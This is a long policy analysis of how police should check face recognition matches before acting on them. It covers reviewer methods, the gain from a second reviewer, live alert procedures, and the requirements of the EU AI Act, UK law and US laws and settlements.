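Much of the written guidance on comparing faces originated with the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group (FISWG), a group of practitioners. OSAC's *Standard Guide for Facial Comparison* (2022), a proposed American forensic standard, describes FISWG's preferred method, morphological analysis. The reviewer compares the face part by part, looking, for example, at the shape and position of each ear and then at details such as the lobe. The reviewer also compares scars, moles and tattoos. ASTM, an international standards body, lists the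 features to consider in its *Standard Guide for Facial Image Comparison Feature List for Morphological Analysis*, which refers to FISWG's own list.

Reviewers should describe the facial features they see instead of sorting them into types such as "round face" or "Roman nose", because people disagree about where the types begin and end. OSAC lets reviewers overlay the two images as an aid, but only if both were taken from the same viewpoint. It rules out identifying people by measuring distances on the face, since a different lens or a slight turn of the head changes the measurements. It also does not accept a general impression of likeness as a method, although people recognise their friends that way.

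The evidence for comparing feature by feature is decent but indirect. OSAC cites research that found the method accurate, and otherwise relies on practitioners' collective experience. Forensic examiners use the method and do well, but they may also have more talent and patience than most people. Training in the method has had mixed results.

The Major Cities Chiefs Association suggests reviewing candidates in two passes to save time. The examiner first discards the obvious mismatches and then compares each remaining candidate with the probe image in detail. To accept a candidate, the examiner must be able to describe several similarities, preferably from two or three parts of the face. Matching details of the nose, ear and mouth are stronger evidence than several matching details of one ear.

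Face recognition software selects candidates because they look like the person in the probe image, so an examiner who searches for similarities will usually find some, even if the candidate is someone else. A difference is more informative if the camera angle, the light or the passage of time cannot explain it. For example, if the man in the footage had no scar like Dillon's, the number of other similarities would not have mattered.

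The Metropolitan Police require a written report on every match that a reviewer accepts. The reviewer must name the features that look similar and confirm that they have considered the quality of both images, the lighting and the time between the photographs. The investigator can then check the named features against the suspect's face. The report would be more useful if reviewers also had to list and explain each difference.

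### "No match" and "inconclusive"

Most participants in Stewart and Kukucka's experiment picked somebody even though the robber was absent. A form should therefore treat "no match" as a normal result and require no more explanation for it than for a match. The Major Cities Chiefs Association goes further and says that if two candidates both seem to match, the examiner should report no lead. This is sensible because, unless both photographs show the same man, at least one match must be false and the examiner has not established which.

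The "inconclusive" option is for pictures that do not contain enough detail for an answer. Without it, reviewers have to give such pairs a weak yes or a weak no, and the investigator cannot tell these from confident answers. After an inconclusive result, the investigator should look for a better frame from the same camera or a more recent reference photograph. If neither is available, the investigation continues without the face comparison.

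Police who reject every candidate may still be able to identify the person later. The Metropolitan Police can keep the picture of an unidentified person and compare it with the probe images in later searches. Staff must review whether they still need the picture every three to nine months, depending on the offence.

### How a review differs from a forensic examination

The FISWG and OSAC guidelines both divide face comparison into assessment, review and examination, carried out by an assessor, a reviewer and an examiner respectively. "Reviewer" therefore has a narrower meaning in these guidelines than in most discussions of police checks.

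| | Assessment | Review | Examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual purpose | Screening people at a border or entrance, often in real time | Finding leads for an investigation | Providing evidence for court |
| What is compared | Two images, or an image and a person | Images | Images |
| Written record | Often none | Sometimes required | Usually detailed |
| Check by a second person | Rare | Possible | Expected |

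An officer who checks a live alert makes an assessment, and a trained operator who goes through a candidate list makes a review. The Metropolitan Police attach a warning to each accepted match that it is "NOT an expert facial comparison" and does not meet the legal requirements for evidence of recognition. The quicker review still influences whom police arrest. The force can provide an expert comparison after it has charged somebody, which is too late to prevent a mistaken arrest.

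A police force could ask a facial examiner to compare the images earlier when a face is the main evidence. In Phillips and colleagues' 2018 test, examiners did somewhat better than staff who make quicker comparisons. But even a perfect comparison would not show that the man in the picture committed the offence. Calling the suspect's employer to check whether he was at work would often help more and take less time.

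The International Association for Identification (IAI), a professional body for forensic specialists, offers no certificate in face identification, so a police force cannot ask examiners for one. But the IAI says that skilled practitioners should spend at least half their working time on face identification.

### What a second reviewer adds

The Major Cities Chiefs Association recommends that a second examiner confirm every lead. European Union law also requires two people to confirm a match in some cases. The benefit of a second examiner can be calculated from Edakoth and colleagues' test, in which untrained volunteers accepted 21 per cent of the hardest false pairs and 67 per cent of the true ones.

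If two such people make their mistakes independently, both will accept about 4 per cent (0.21 × 0.21) of the false matches and only about 45 per cent (0.67 × 0.67) of the true ones. Of 1,000 false and 1,000 true matches, both would accept 44 false and 449 true ones, while one reviewer alone would accept 210 false and 670 true ones.

Each reviewer could instead rate the likeness on a scale, and the force could average the two ratings and accept pairs above a cut-off. Averaging partly cancels out the reviewers' separate errors. The measure *d'* describes how well a person tells true pairs from false ones. If the two reviewers are equally good and independent, averaging multiplies *d'* by the square root of two, from 1.24 to about 1.75.

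| Rule | False matches accepted | True matches accepted | Acceptance multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 21% | 67% | 3.2 |
| Both must accept | 4% | 45% | 10 |
| One acceptance out of two is enough | 38% | 89% | 2.4 |
| Average, with the cut-off set to keep 67% of true matches | 9% | 67% | 7 |
| Average, with the cut-off set to let through 4% of false matches | 4% | 52% | 12 |

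Averaging two reviewers' confidence ratings works better than requiring both to accept a match, because it keeps more true matches for the same number of false ones. A confident "same" can outweigh a hesitant "different". However, a force has to collect ratings on known pairs to find the right cut-off, whereas any police station can require both reviewers to accept without collecting such data. Averaging also works badly if one reviewer is much weaker than the other.

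Both methods gain less when reviewers make the same mistakes, which will happen even if they never confer, because some pairs are harder than others. Suppose that three-quarters of the false pairs fool 8 per cent of reviewers, while the rest are close lookalikes that fool 60 per cent. On average, reviewers still accept 21 per cent of false pairs, but two reviewers will now both accept between 9 and 10 per cent, more than double the earlier figure. If true pairs vary in a similar way, so that half convince 90 per cent of reviewers and the other half 44 per cent, both reviewers will accept about 50 per cent of them. Their agreement then multiplies the odds that a match is true by about 5 instead of 10. With averaging, if the reviewers' impressions had a correlation of 0.5, keeping 67 per cent of the true matches would mean accepting about 16 per cent of the false ones.

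A second reviewer who knows the first reviewer's answer adds even less, since people follow another person's answer as readily as a computer's. The Major Cities Chiefs Association allows the second examiner either to repeat the whole search or just to read the first examiner's report. Reading the report is quicker and can expose bad reasoning, but it directs the second examiner to the similarities that convinced the first. The second examiner is then checking the report more than comparing the faces afresh.

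A force can get a fresh comparison with little extra work by sending the second reviewer only the pair of images, without names or opinions. If the second reviewer receives only accepted matches, though, they will know that the first reviewer accepted each pair. Mixing in some rejected pairs solves this and requires only a few extra comparisons. When the two reviewers disagree, the result should be inconclusive unless a better picture settles it. If a sergeant persuades the doubting reviewer to change their mind, that reviewer's signature no longer represents an independent opinion.

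Under the Metropolitan Police policy, a reviewer who is inclined to reject a match because of poor image quality, lighting or similar factors should consider asking a colleague first. The policy does not suggest doing so before accepting a match. This helps to keep true matches that come from poor images, but it moves the procedure towards the rule in which one reviewer's acceptance is enough, which lets through the most false matches. It would be reasonable in a search for a missing person, but for a suspect whom police may arrest, the second opinion should come before the reviewer accepts a match.

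### Scores, rank and case details

The Metropolitan Police show reviewers each candidate's score and rank, and tell them not to assume that a highly ranked candidate is a match. This instruction may not be enough, because rank swayed even fingerprint examiners. Experiments with scores had mixed results.

A candidate's rank is also useful information. With good pictures, the right face nearly always ranks first if it is in the database, so a reviewer who picks the fourteenth candidate has probably made a mistake. It may be best to shuffle the list and hide the scores until the reviewer has recorded an answer, then reveal the original ranks and scores. If the chosen candidate ranked low, the reviewer would look again. A high rank should carry less weight, because some face comes first in every list, even when the right person isn't on it. This procedure seems unlikely to do much harm, but a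 force should test it before assuming that it reduces errors.

The case for withholding criminal records is stronger, because they influenced whom people picked in Stewart and Kukucka's experiment. To reduce this kind of bias, the Major Cities Chiefs Association recommends that examiners have no direct involvement in the investigation. Yet it also says that information about the case can help examiners eliminate or confirm a candidate. Both points can hold if someone sorts the information before it reaches the examiner. In a shop theft, for example, the examiner needs to know when each photograph was taken and that a witness saw a tattoo on the thief's neck. If the candidate once stole a car or lives near the shop, that information should go instead to the investigator, who can weigh it separately from the facial comparison.

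Reviewers who are kept separate from the investigation may never learn whether they were right. The association reports that face recognition units often struggle to find out what happened in a case. Investigators should therefore have to tell the reviewers the outcome, including the reason if they rule the person out.

### Choosing and testing reviewers

Accuracy varies widely between reviewers and does not seem to grow with experience, so selecting reviewers by a test is likely to help more than appointing the unit's longest-serving members. One reviewer with a *d'* of 1.75 would be as accurate as the mean rating of two average volunteers, and would take half the working time.

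The test used to select staff should resemble the work they will do. Super-recognisers did much worse on candidate lists than on pairs of faces, so a force that recruits them for retrospective searches should test them on lists, including some that don't contain the person being sought. The force should record false acceptances and missed matches separately. Small forces may have few suitable people to choose from, and could share a unit with neighbouring forces.

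Even good reviewers may become less alert when nearly every match they see is right. Airports deal with a similar problem by inserting fictional weapons into X-ray images of real luggage. Police could insert pairs of images known to show different people among real matches, tell staff that they do so, and reveal the answer immediately after each decision. If the Met added 210 such pairs to a year's 2,100 live alerts, its officers would see a false match about once in 11 alerts instead of once in 180.

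Testing reviewers on false matches requires pairs of lookalikes. The "Blue Watchlist" of police staff would not provide this test, because it only shows whether the system finds people on it. A force cannot simply save lookalike pairs from real operations, because the College of Policing tells forces to delete false alerts within 31 days, so it would have to use consenting volunteers. It would also have to make sure that no test pair sends an officer after a passer-by. Such tests are not proven to keep face reviewers alert, and too many could make people reject true matches.

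In a retrospective search, there is rarely a good reason to limit the time reviewers spend on each face, and doing so would lead to more mistakes. Long sessions also lead to more mistakes, so it makes more sense to limit reviewers' hours at the screen.

### From an accepted match to a decision

Once a reviewer has accepted a match, the investigator should first look for quick ways to prove it wrong. Police records may show that the suspect was in prison on the day of the offence. This check takes minutes, but it works only if the person making it reads the dates. The investigator should then make enquiries that could either support or undermine the match, such as checking work timesheets or phone location. A photo line-up should not be one of these enquiries, because it tests the same resemblance again. The Major Cities Chiefs Association suggests that the report sent to investigators should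 include any policy against relying on a photo line-up.

The Metropolitan Police call an accepted match an intelligence lead that needs further investigation, and suggest records checks, local enquiries and comparison with other information in the case. They do not require corroboration before an arrest. An officer who receives a match may consider whether it gives reasonable grounds for suspicion, much as if the officer had recognised the suspect from a description. In their standard message to investigators, however, the police require a recorded reason for any decision to take no further action.

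A box on the form for evidence that does not come from the face would be at least as useful. An officer who wants to make an arrest would have to fill it in or write "none". In Kimberlee Williams's case, the detective's honest entry would have been "none", and a supervisor or magistrate could then have asked why. No experiment shows how many arrests such a box would prevent, and officers could learn to fill it with a line-up result, which also relies on the face. But the box would take almost no effort to add, and the next person to read the file could see when there was no other evidence.

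### Checking a live alert

In a live deployment, the same steps have to be completed in the time it takes somebody to walk down a street. The College of Policing gives the decision to an "engagement officer", helped by the operator at the screen. The engagement officer may then speak to the person. The Home Office's *Live Facial Recognition Standard Operating Procedures* (2026), for immigration enforcement at ports, set out a process with more steps. A police officer reviews the alert and, if satisfied, refers it to an immigration officer. If the immigration officer agrees, they send a description of the person to a colleague, who makes the approach.

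In this chain, the faces are compared twice before anyone moves, which is good, although the second officer knows what the first one decided. The weak point is the message to the engagement officer. The procedures require engagement officers to be satisfied that there is a match before they approach anyone, but an officer who has only a description, such as "man in a green coat", cannot judge that and may even approach a different man in a green coat. The message should include both pictures and identify who has compared them. It should be sent only after the operator has finished comparing the faces, unlike some of the messages in the London trials.

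The officer in the street then compares the watchlist photograph with the person, which nobody at the screen could do. This officer can see the face from several angles and can see how tall the person is. They can still be wrong, as passport officers sometimes were, and at Romford the second look only added stops. To make the second look a real check, a force should require both officers to agree before a stop, except where the person on the watchlist is in danger.

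Officers usually have more time to check a match than it seems. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) records 33 alerts over 22 hours in the year's first four deployments. That is one every 40 minutes on average, so officers have no backlog of alerts to clear. Their time is limited because the person is walking away, covering about 14 metres in ten seconds at a normal pace. An officer standing a little further down the street has more time to make the comparison without losing the person.

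A mistaken match is likely to come to light sooner if the officer begins by asking for information that could contradict it as well as confirm it. A 2023 Metropolitan Police leaflet, however, tells the public that the officer will ask for information that confirms their identity. "What's your name?" is a better opening than "Are you Daniel?" because it does not supply the answer. A different name does not prove the match wrong, since a wanted man has reason to lie, but a driving licence in that name, or the absence of a tattoo mentioned in the watchlist entry, should count heavily against the match. The officer can also say at the start that the match may be wrong, which invites the person to help correct it.

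The procedure should also make someone responsible for ending the stop, so that officers do not detain someone who has identity documents for as long as Shaun Thompson says they detained him. A rule could require officers to let a person go once a document contradicts the match, unless they can state a reason to doubt the document. Under the Home Office procedures, failing to prove one's identity is not in itself an offence, and avoiding the cameras is not enough to justify further inquiry. The officer must report the outcome to the operator after each approach, so that the operator at least learns which mistaken matches led to one.

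### Matching the check to the action

How much checking an action needs depends on how much harm a mistake would do and whether police could undo it. A check that is adequate before a conversation can be far too weak before an arrest. An apology can more or less make up for a mistaken two-minute conversation, but it could not restore the stone crab season that Robert Dillon lost. The table sets out one reasonable scale, though no force has shown by experiment where the steps should fall.

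| Action | If the match is wrong | Check before acting |
|---|---|---|
| Look up police records | The person probably never knows | One reviewer accepts the match |
| Ask a passer-by's name | A few awkward minutes | Operator and street officer both accept the match |
| Phone an employer | Some embarrassment, less if the caller does not mention a crime | One reviewer accepts the match, and records do not rule the person out |
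| Arrest | Hours in a cell and an arrest record | Two reviewers accept the match independently, and other evidence links the person to the offence |
| Charge and ask for detention | Months in jail, loss of work or home | As for an arrest, and somebody outside the investigation has looked into the suspect's alibi |

Police may have to act before getting a second opinion when somebody is in danger. If an alert indicates that a man has abducted a child and is about to board a train with her, an officer should stop him, even if the match is more likely wrong than right. But the danger does not make the match any more likely to be right, so it justifies only the action needed to remove the danger. Officers can keep the man off the train while they find out who he and the child are, but any decision to charge him can wait.

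Existing procedures treat urgency in roughly this way. According to the College of Policing, an inspector can authorise a live deployment in an emergency that would otherwise need a superintendent's approval, but trained staff must still review the alerts. The Home Office tells immigration officers to make enough enquiries before an arrest to be satisfied that they have grounds for it. If an uncooperative person makes that impossible, and the officer honestly believes an arrest is necessary, the officer must make the checks as soon as practicable afterwards and review the decision.

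Few of the documented wrongful arrests required a decision within minutes. Police arrested Robert Dillon nine months after the incident at the restaurant, and Kimberlee Williams 18 months after the bank fraud. In both cases, they had time for every check in the table.

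## What do laws and courts require before police act on a face match?

To get warrants for Robert Dillon and Kimberlee Williams, officers had to persuade a judge or magistrate that they had probable cause, and in both cases face comparisons were enough. Some laws, settlements and official codes now set further requirements, each of which prevents different mistakes. Depending on the rule, a person must look at the match before anyone acts on it, competent people must confirm it, or police must have evidence that does not come from the match.

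| What went wrong | A person must look | Competent people must confirm | Independent evidence must exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software matched someone to a person of the other sex | Prevents it | Prevents it | Prevents an arrest |
| An innocent man closely resembles the culprit | Sometimes prevents it | Prevents it more often | Usually prevents an arrest |
| A witness picks the software's candidate from a line-up | No help | No help | Helps only if such a line-up does not count as evidence |
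| The face is the right one, but a stranger used the man's photographs | No help | No help | Helps if the evidence must link the man to the offence |
| An officer leaves contrary evidence out of a warrant application | No help | No help | Helps only if somebody else reads the file |

A rule that a person must look at the match is the easiest to obey. It rules out arrests and fines that no person has considered, but in most of the documented wrongful arrests, somebody had looked at the match. A rule that reviewers must be competent adds more protection if somebody has measured their accuracy.

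Independent evidence can raise the odds that a match is right much more than a second reviewer can. In an earlier example, a match had odds of about 4 to 1 of being right, and one reviewer's approval raised them to about 13 to 1. Agreement from a second reviewer who tends to make the same mistakes would raise them to about 20 to 1. Suppose that police instead find that the suspect's phone was near the shop at the time. If this would be true of 60 per cent of culprits and 2 per cent of innocent lookalikes, the odds rise thirtyfold, from 13 to 1 to nearly 400 to 1. These percentages are invented, and some independent evidence is weaker. If police learn only that the suspect lives in the same city, which might be true of 80 per cent of culprits and 20 per cent of innocent lookalikes, the odds rise fourfold, to about 50 to 1.

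### Two reviewers under the EU's AI Act

Under the European Union's AI Act, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, nobody may take an "action or decision" based on a remote biometric identification until at least two people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately verified and confirmed it. Remote biometric identification means identifying people, typically at a distance, by comparing them with a database. The rule therefore covers live and retrospective face searches, but not one-to-one comparison or number plates. Read literally, "action" includes stopping someone in the street.

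The rule's exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum applies only where EU or national law treats the two-person check as disproportionate. In a country without such a law, police would need two reviewers. But a parliament could add a single clause to excuse its police, the users whose mistakes are most likely to lead to an arrest.

A recital, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, makes the requirement lighter. The text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya allows the operator of the system to be one of the two people, and says that automatically recording both checks in the system's logs could be enough. This avoids paperwork, but the system could log two button presses even if neither person looked carefully.

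A second reviewer adds much less if they already know the first one's answer. Despite the word "separately", neither the article nor the recital requires police to hide that answer, though a force could do so to get two independent opinions.

Article 14 mainly addresses the companies that supply these systems. A supplier must either build the oversight measures into the product or specify them for the police to carry out. It must also enable reviewers to understand the system's limits, to override it, and to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness alone may not prevent that bias, since the computer's labels swayed even the people whom Fysh and Bindemann had told to ignore them.

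The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to competent, trained people and give them authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum accuracy for the reviewers. A police force could therefore appoint two officers who had attended a course but never taken a face-matching test.

### Decisions based "solely" on a match

Article 26(10) of the EU AI Act bars police from relying solely on the output of a retrospective search to make a decision with an "adverse legal effect" on a person. The Act has a similar rule for live searches, which the European Commission's *Recital 35* repeats. An arrest plainly has such an effect, but it is less clear whether a two-minute conversation in the street does.

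The word "solely" is harder to interpret. Suppose an officer compares the two pictures, agrees with the software and arrests the man. One could argue that the decision rests partly on the officer's own judgement, in which case the article requires only that a person check the match. One could also argue that the officer merely approved the output, and that the article requires evidence beyond the match itself.

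The second reading fits the wording better. A 2016 EU directive on police data already restricts decisions based solely on "automated processing", a test that depends on whether a person took part. Article 26(10) instead refers to the "output", which suggests that a decision needs some other basis. Police might still try to count a line-up as that other basis, as officers in Jacksonville did. The article does not say that the additional evidence must be independent of the match.

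Police also need permission for some retrospective searches. To search for a particular suspect or convicted offender, they must ask a judge or another authority whose decisions are binding, either beforehand or within 48 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop and delete the data from the search. They do not need permission to initially identify a potential suspect from "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence".

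This exception can cover a search to identify an unknown face in CCTV footage. This kind of search is also the most likely to bring an uninvolved person into a case, as it did with Dillon. The permission mainly protects privacy, by preventing police from following a known person through hours of footage without good reason. It was apparently not designed to catch wrong matches.

Two other duties would help someone police have wrongly matched. Police must document each use of a retrospective system in the case file, whereas the warrant application for Kimberlee Williams did not mention the search. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's part in a decision that affects them, although other laws can restrict that right. Breaking the duties in Article 26 can lead to a fine of up to €15 million, according to *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up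 copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. Each member state decides how far fines apply to its public authorities.

### Which European rules apply now

The EU's rules on live searches are already in force, but those on retrospective searches and two-person confirmation are not. In July 2026, the EU postponed most duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus. The amended dates are in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the postponement.

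| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| No adverse decision based solely on a live match | In force since 2 February 2025 |
| Two people must confirm an identification: Article 14(5) | 2 December 2027 |
| No adverse decision based solely on a retrospective match: Article 26(10) | 2 December 2027 |
| The two rules above, for systems that public authorities already had and have not significantly redesigned | By 2 August 2030 |

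The August 2030 deadline matters because police keep software for years. A force that starts using a system in 2026 and does not significantly change its design has until then to comply. The extra time lets forces plan training and replace old equipment, but they could have a second officer compare two photographs without doing either.

Until then, the 2016 directive offers some protection. It forbids decisions that have an adverse legal effect on someone and are based solely on automated processing, unless a law authorises them and gives the person a right to human intervention. An officer can probably satisfy the directive by glancing at the match and agreeing.

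The AI Act has stricter rules for live searches, which police may make in public places only for listed purposes. The text reproduced by Prighter, a compliance firm, allows searches for missing people, certain victims, and suspects in listed offences with a maximum sentence of at least four years, as well as searches to prevent a serious and imminent threat. Many of the people on a British watchlist would not fit any of these categories.

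### What is law in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom is outside the EU and has no statute specifically on police face recognition. Home Secretary Shabana Mahmood told a House of Lords committee that police nevertheless have a legal basis for using it. Biometric Update's *UK Home Secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation* reports that she referred to case law, common law powers and data protection duties.

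The government's Surveillance Camera Code of Practice, issued under the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, requires human intervention before anyone uses face recognition to make a decision that adversely affects a person. It does not require the person who intervenes to be good at comparing faces, or to have any evidence besides the pictures. Police in England and Wales must have regard to the code, and a court can take a breach into account, but a breach does not by itself make a force liable.

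In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal considered what a human check can achieve. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, challenged South Wales Police after they used live face recognition near him twice. The force argued that nobody would be stopped because of the software alone. An operator had to review each match, and an officer had to agree before approaching anyone, so at least two people were involved.

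Bridges won on three grounds, none of which involved a mistaken match. The court held that the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras, and that the force's data protection assessment was inadequate. It also found that the force had breached the public sector equality duty by never taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased. That duty obliges public bodies to consider how their decisions may affect people of different races and sexes.

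The lower court gave weight to the human check when it rejected the equality complaint. The Court of Appeal accepted that the check was a valuable safeguard but did not think it satisfied the equality duty, since people make mistakes too. A force must therefore investigate whether its software is biased, however many officers review the matches. This usefully limits what police can claim for human review, which does not narrow the relative gap between groups if reviewers are equally accurate for everyone.

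*Bridges* leaves open what police should do once a test has found bias. The equality duty requires them to consider the problem properly, not to achieve a particular result. The Home Office defended the old Police National Database algorithm by pointing to human involvement throughout the process. After *Bridges*, that involvement would not have excused police from testing the algorithm, but they could still cite it as one reason to use the algorithm after the test.

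UK law does not require corroboration before an arrest. An officer must have reasonable grounds for suspicion and believe that the arrest is necessary. The Metropolitan Police accept that a face match may provide the grounds for suspicion. Someone can therefore be held overnight because of a comparison that prosecutors could not use to identify him at trial.

### What the UK government has promised

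On 4 November 2026 the government published the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), its response to a consultation that closed in February. The proposals are not yet law. The government intends to create a statutory framework with specific powers and obligations for police and other public bodies. A new independent body would take over the work of existing overseers, monitor compliance and enforce standards.

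Biometric Update reports that the new body would be able to pause deployments, and that police would have to show through independent tests that their software does not discriminate. This would make part of the lesson of *Bridges* an explicit duty. The government also accepts that police should use the technology only when it is necessary and proportionate. According to Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality*, the law will require police to justify its use against specific criteria.

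These measures deal mainly with whether police should use face recognition in a given place and whether the software is sound. They would not stop an officer from accepting a match to a lookalike, even when the deployment is well justified and the software is unbiased. Preventing that requires a rule about what must happen between the match and the arrest.

How binding any such rule is will depend on whether the government puts it in the planned Police Reform Bill or in a code of practice. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, asked on 17 November which safeguards would go into each, according to Biometric Update's *UK biometrics commissioner warns facial recognition oversight plans lack detail*. He welcomed the plan for a statutory code but wanted more detail on audits, inspections and compliance. Big Brother Watch objects that codes offer "little legal accountability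 if breached".

Parliament could use the Act to require independent evidence before an arrest, since that basic rule does not depend on the software version. It could leave image quality, reviewer tests and thresholds to a code, which is easier to update, because software may change faster than Parliament can. Ministers could then revise the technical standards but not weaken the protection against arrest on resemblance alone.

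### Detroit and the American states

Peterson, Jackson and colleagues (2023), in *Finding a Broadly Practical Approach for Regulating the Use of Facial Recognition*, found that some American cities had banned police face recognition while elsewhere in the country there were no clear rules. They also listed the concern that courts had paid the subject little attention. Courts have little chance to review these searches if police do not disclose them.

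Many police forces adopted warnings about face matches. The International Association of Chiefs of Police called a search result "a strong clue, and nothing more" and told officers to corroborate it with other facts. According to Wessler, Detroit's September 2019 policy stated in capital letters that a result was not a positive identification, but Detroit police still arrested Porcha Woodruff in 2023. Wessler also describes an Indiana arrest warrant based on a detective's statement that he had watched the footage and used Clearview AI to "positively identify" the suspect. A judge reading that statement could tell that the detective had watched the footage, but not whether anyone had looked for other evidence.

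Detroit adopted stricter rules in 2024 to settle a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom its officers had wrongly arrested. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion article, summarises the terms:

- Police may not hold a line-up based only on a face recognition lead.
- A lead and an identification from the resulting line-up are not enough to seek an arrest warrant.
- Detectives must document independent, reliable evidence and have a supervisor review it.

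The settlement binds only Detroit, and the federal court can enforce it for four years. Its main advance is to restrict line-ups, which officers could still treat as further investigation under the older warnings. Had the same terms applied in Jacksonville, detectives could not have shown witnesses Jalil Richardson's photograph until they had evidence other than his face connecting him with the stolen car. The supervisor's review gives a second person a chance to ask what that evidence is.

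The opinion article suggests that other places test a case by asking what reliable evidence would remain in the file without the software's suggested name. The test needs care, because police usually investigate a suspect only after they have his name. Phone records obtained because of the match are still independent of it if they would place him at the scene whatever he looked like. A witness's choice at a line-up is not independent, because it depends on his appearance.

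State legislatures have mostly tried to prevent arrests based on a match alone. Washington's 2020 law bars police from using a match as the sole basis for probable cause, and Maine and Alabama passed similar restrictions in 2021 and 2022. Under these laws, as under the EU's rule on retrospective searches, an officer can add weak evidence or a line-up and then argue that the match is no longer the sole basis.

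Maryland went further in 2024 with a law that allows a match to contribute to probable cause only if additional, independently obtained evidence supports it. Prosecutors must also disclose the use of face recognition to the defence. The law was not yet in force when a detective sought a warrant for Kimberlee Williams based only on comparisons of her photographs. Under it, the detective would have needed other evidence before applying, and her lawyers would have learned of the search.

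In 2022, Virginia barred police from citing a face match in a sworn statement to establish probable cause for a warrant, although a defendant can use a match as evidence of innocence. This prevents a magistrate from giving the match too much weight, but the magistrate may read about a confident witness without learning that software chose the suspect for the line-up. A better rule would exclude the match from the grounds for arrest but still require police to disclose how they found the suspect.

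Requiring independent evidence will let some guilty people escape arrest, especially when a stranger commits a crime and leaves only a picture. American police generally need a warrant to get detailed records of where a suspect's phone has been, and a warrant requires probable cause. If a match cannot provide probable cause, police may be unable to get the evidence that would corroborate or refute it. But they can still make simpler enquiries without a warrant, such as phoning an employer, and in several of the documented cases one of these would have cleared the person.

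Wessler instead argues for strong bans, because police have failed to investigate adequately after a match. In 2024 he counted more than 20 American jurisdictions with such bans. A ban prevents every wrongful arrest that starts with a police face search, but it also deprives police of correct matches. Whether a ban is worthwhile depends partly on whether rules like Detroit's work, and the failure of warnings alone does not show that those rules would fail.

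### Western Australia's rule for live alerts

Under Western Australia's policy for its live trial, an alert alone gives officers no grounds to arrest somebody or use any other police power, according to Eurasia Review. Officers can still approach someone and ask their name. The rule is stricter than the British practice that Fussey describes, in which a match can count as reasonable suspicion for a stop and search.

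When a live alert matches a passer-by to a man wanted on a court warrant, police need independent evidence that he is that man, such as a driving licence or a distinctive tattoo. Somebody must also confirm that the warrant is still active.

### Can a requirement for human review do harm?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that rules on human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and concluded that the evidence suggests people cannot provide the oversight these policies require, because they struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong and often fail to correct it. The promise of oversight still reassures the public, which lets governments adopt tools that would otherwise meet more resistance. Green also warns that a ban on "solely" automated decisions encourages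 agencies to add a superficial human step.

His first claim is too strong for face matching, because even the untrained volunteers in Edakoth and colleagues' test rejected most false pairs. The evidence supports the narrower claim that they let through too many lookalikes for their approval to justify an arrest.

His point about reassurance is harder to test, because nobody can observe what a government would have done without the promise of a human check. But the Home Office's defence of the Police National Database algorithm fits his point well, because the department relied on reviewers whom the laboratory had not tested.

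Green wants an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm is suitable and that the planned human oversight works. He also wants the public to have a say in approving it. He does not propose removing people from decisions. For a police force, this would mean testing its reviewers on false matches from its own software. If they accepted one in five, the force would have to explain what else would protect people who are wrongly matched.

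The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes another danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). When an automated system fails, people blame the nearest human operator, even if that operator had little control over it, and the system keeps its reputation. She compares the operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The Pinellas sheriff's office may have shifted blame in this way when it called Dillon's arrest "a people problem".

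Elish's idea should not excuse everyone who works with a machine. The officer who investigated Dillon had a great deal of control, and he left contrary evidence out of his application. A constable at a live deployment has less control if the operator has told her the match is good and she has seconds to find the person in a crowd. Blaming her would not change the threshold, the watchlist or the radio message that sent her there.

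One can accept both criticisms and still want the law to require a named person. In the United Kingdom, the arresting officer must personally suspect the individual. The House of Lords held in *O'Hara* (1996) that the officer may rely on information from others but not on a bare order from a superior. Even if the officer is a mediocre judge of faces, this requirement gives the arrested person someone to question about the reasons for the arrest.

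A law could divide responsibility among officers. It could make the arresting officer responsible for having independent evidence, the supervisor for reading the file, and the chief officer for the match threshold and for testing the reviewers. After a wrongful arrest, a court could then ask the arresting officer why she believed the match and the chief how often the force's reviewers accept false matches.

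## How can anyone tell whether the checks work?

Police forces in England and Wales probably don't know how often their reviewers accept false matches. When HMICFRS inspected retrospective face searches in 2026, it found that forces "often didn't have enough management information" to know how effectively they were using the searches, according to Biometric Update. The inspectors also "couldn't establish with certainty" whether the algorithm's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests.

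Police forces can count searches, alerts and arrests fairly easily. Measuring reviewers' accuracy is harder, because somebody has to find out which matches were correct, including the ones that reviewers rejected.

### What a force has to record

An auditor who arrives a year later can use only what officers wrote down at the time.

| Record | What an auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Every search or alert, with the probe image, score and threshold | How many matches reviewers saw, and whether poor pictures explain the errors |
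| Each reviewer's answer before talking to anyone | How accurate each person is alone |
| The answer after talking to a colleague | Whether consultation corrects mistakes or spreads them |
| Every rejected match, with the reason | How many correct matches reviewers may be losing |
| The corroboration, and where it came from | Whether anything except the face supported the next step |
| The action taken | How much harm a mistake did |
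| The eventual truth, and what established it | Which answers were right |

The last entry needs an option for "unknown", because the outcome of a case doesn't reliably show whether the match was right. An innocent person may plead guilty, and prosecutors may drop a case against a guilty one because a witness has moved away. Without that option, staff will be tempted to record a conviction as a correct match and a dropped case as a wrong one. A fingerprint or a solid alibi is better evidence, so the record should name the evidence that settled the question.

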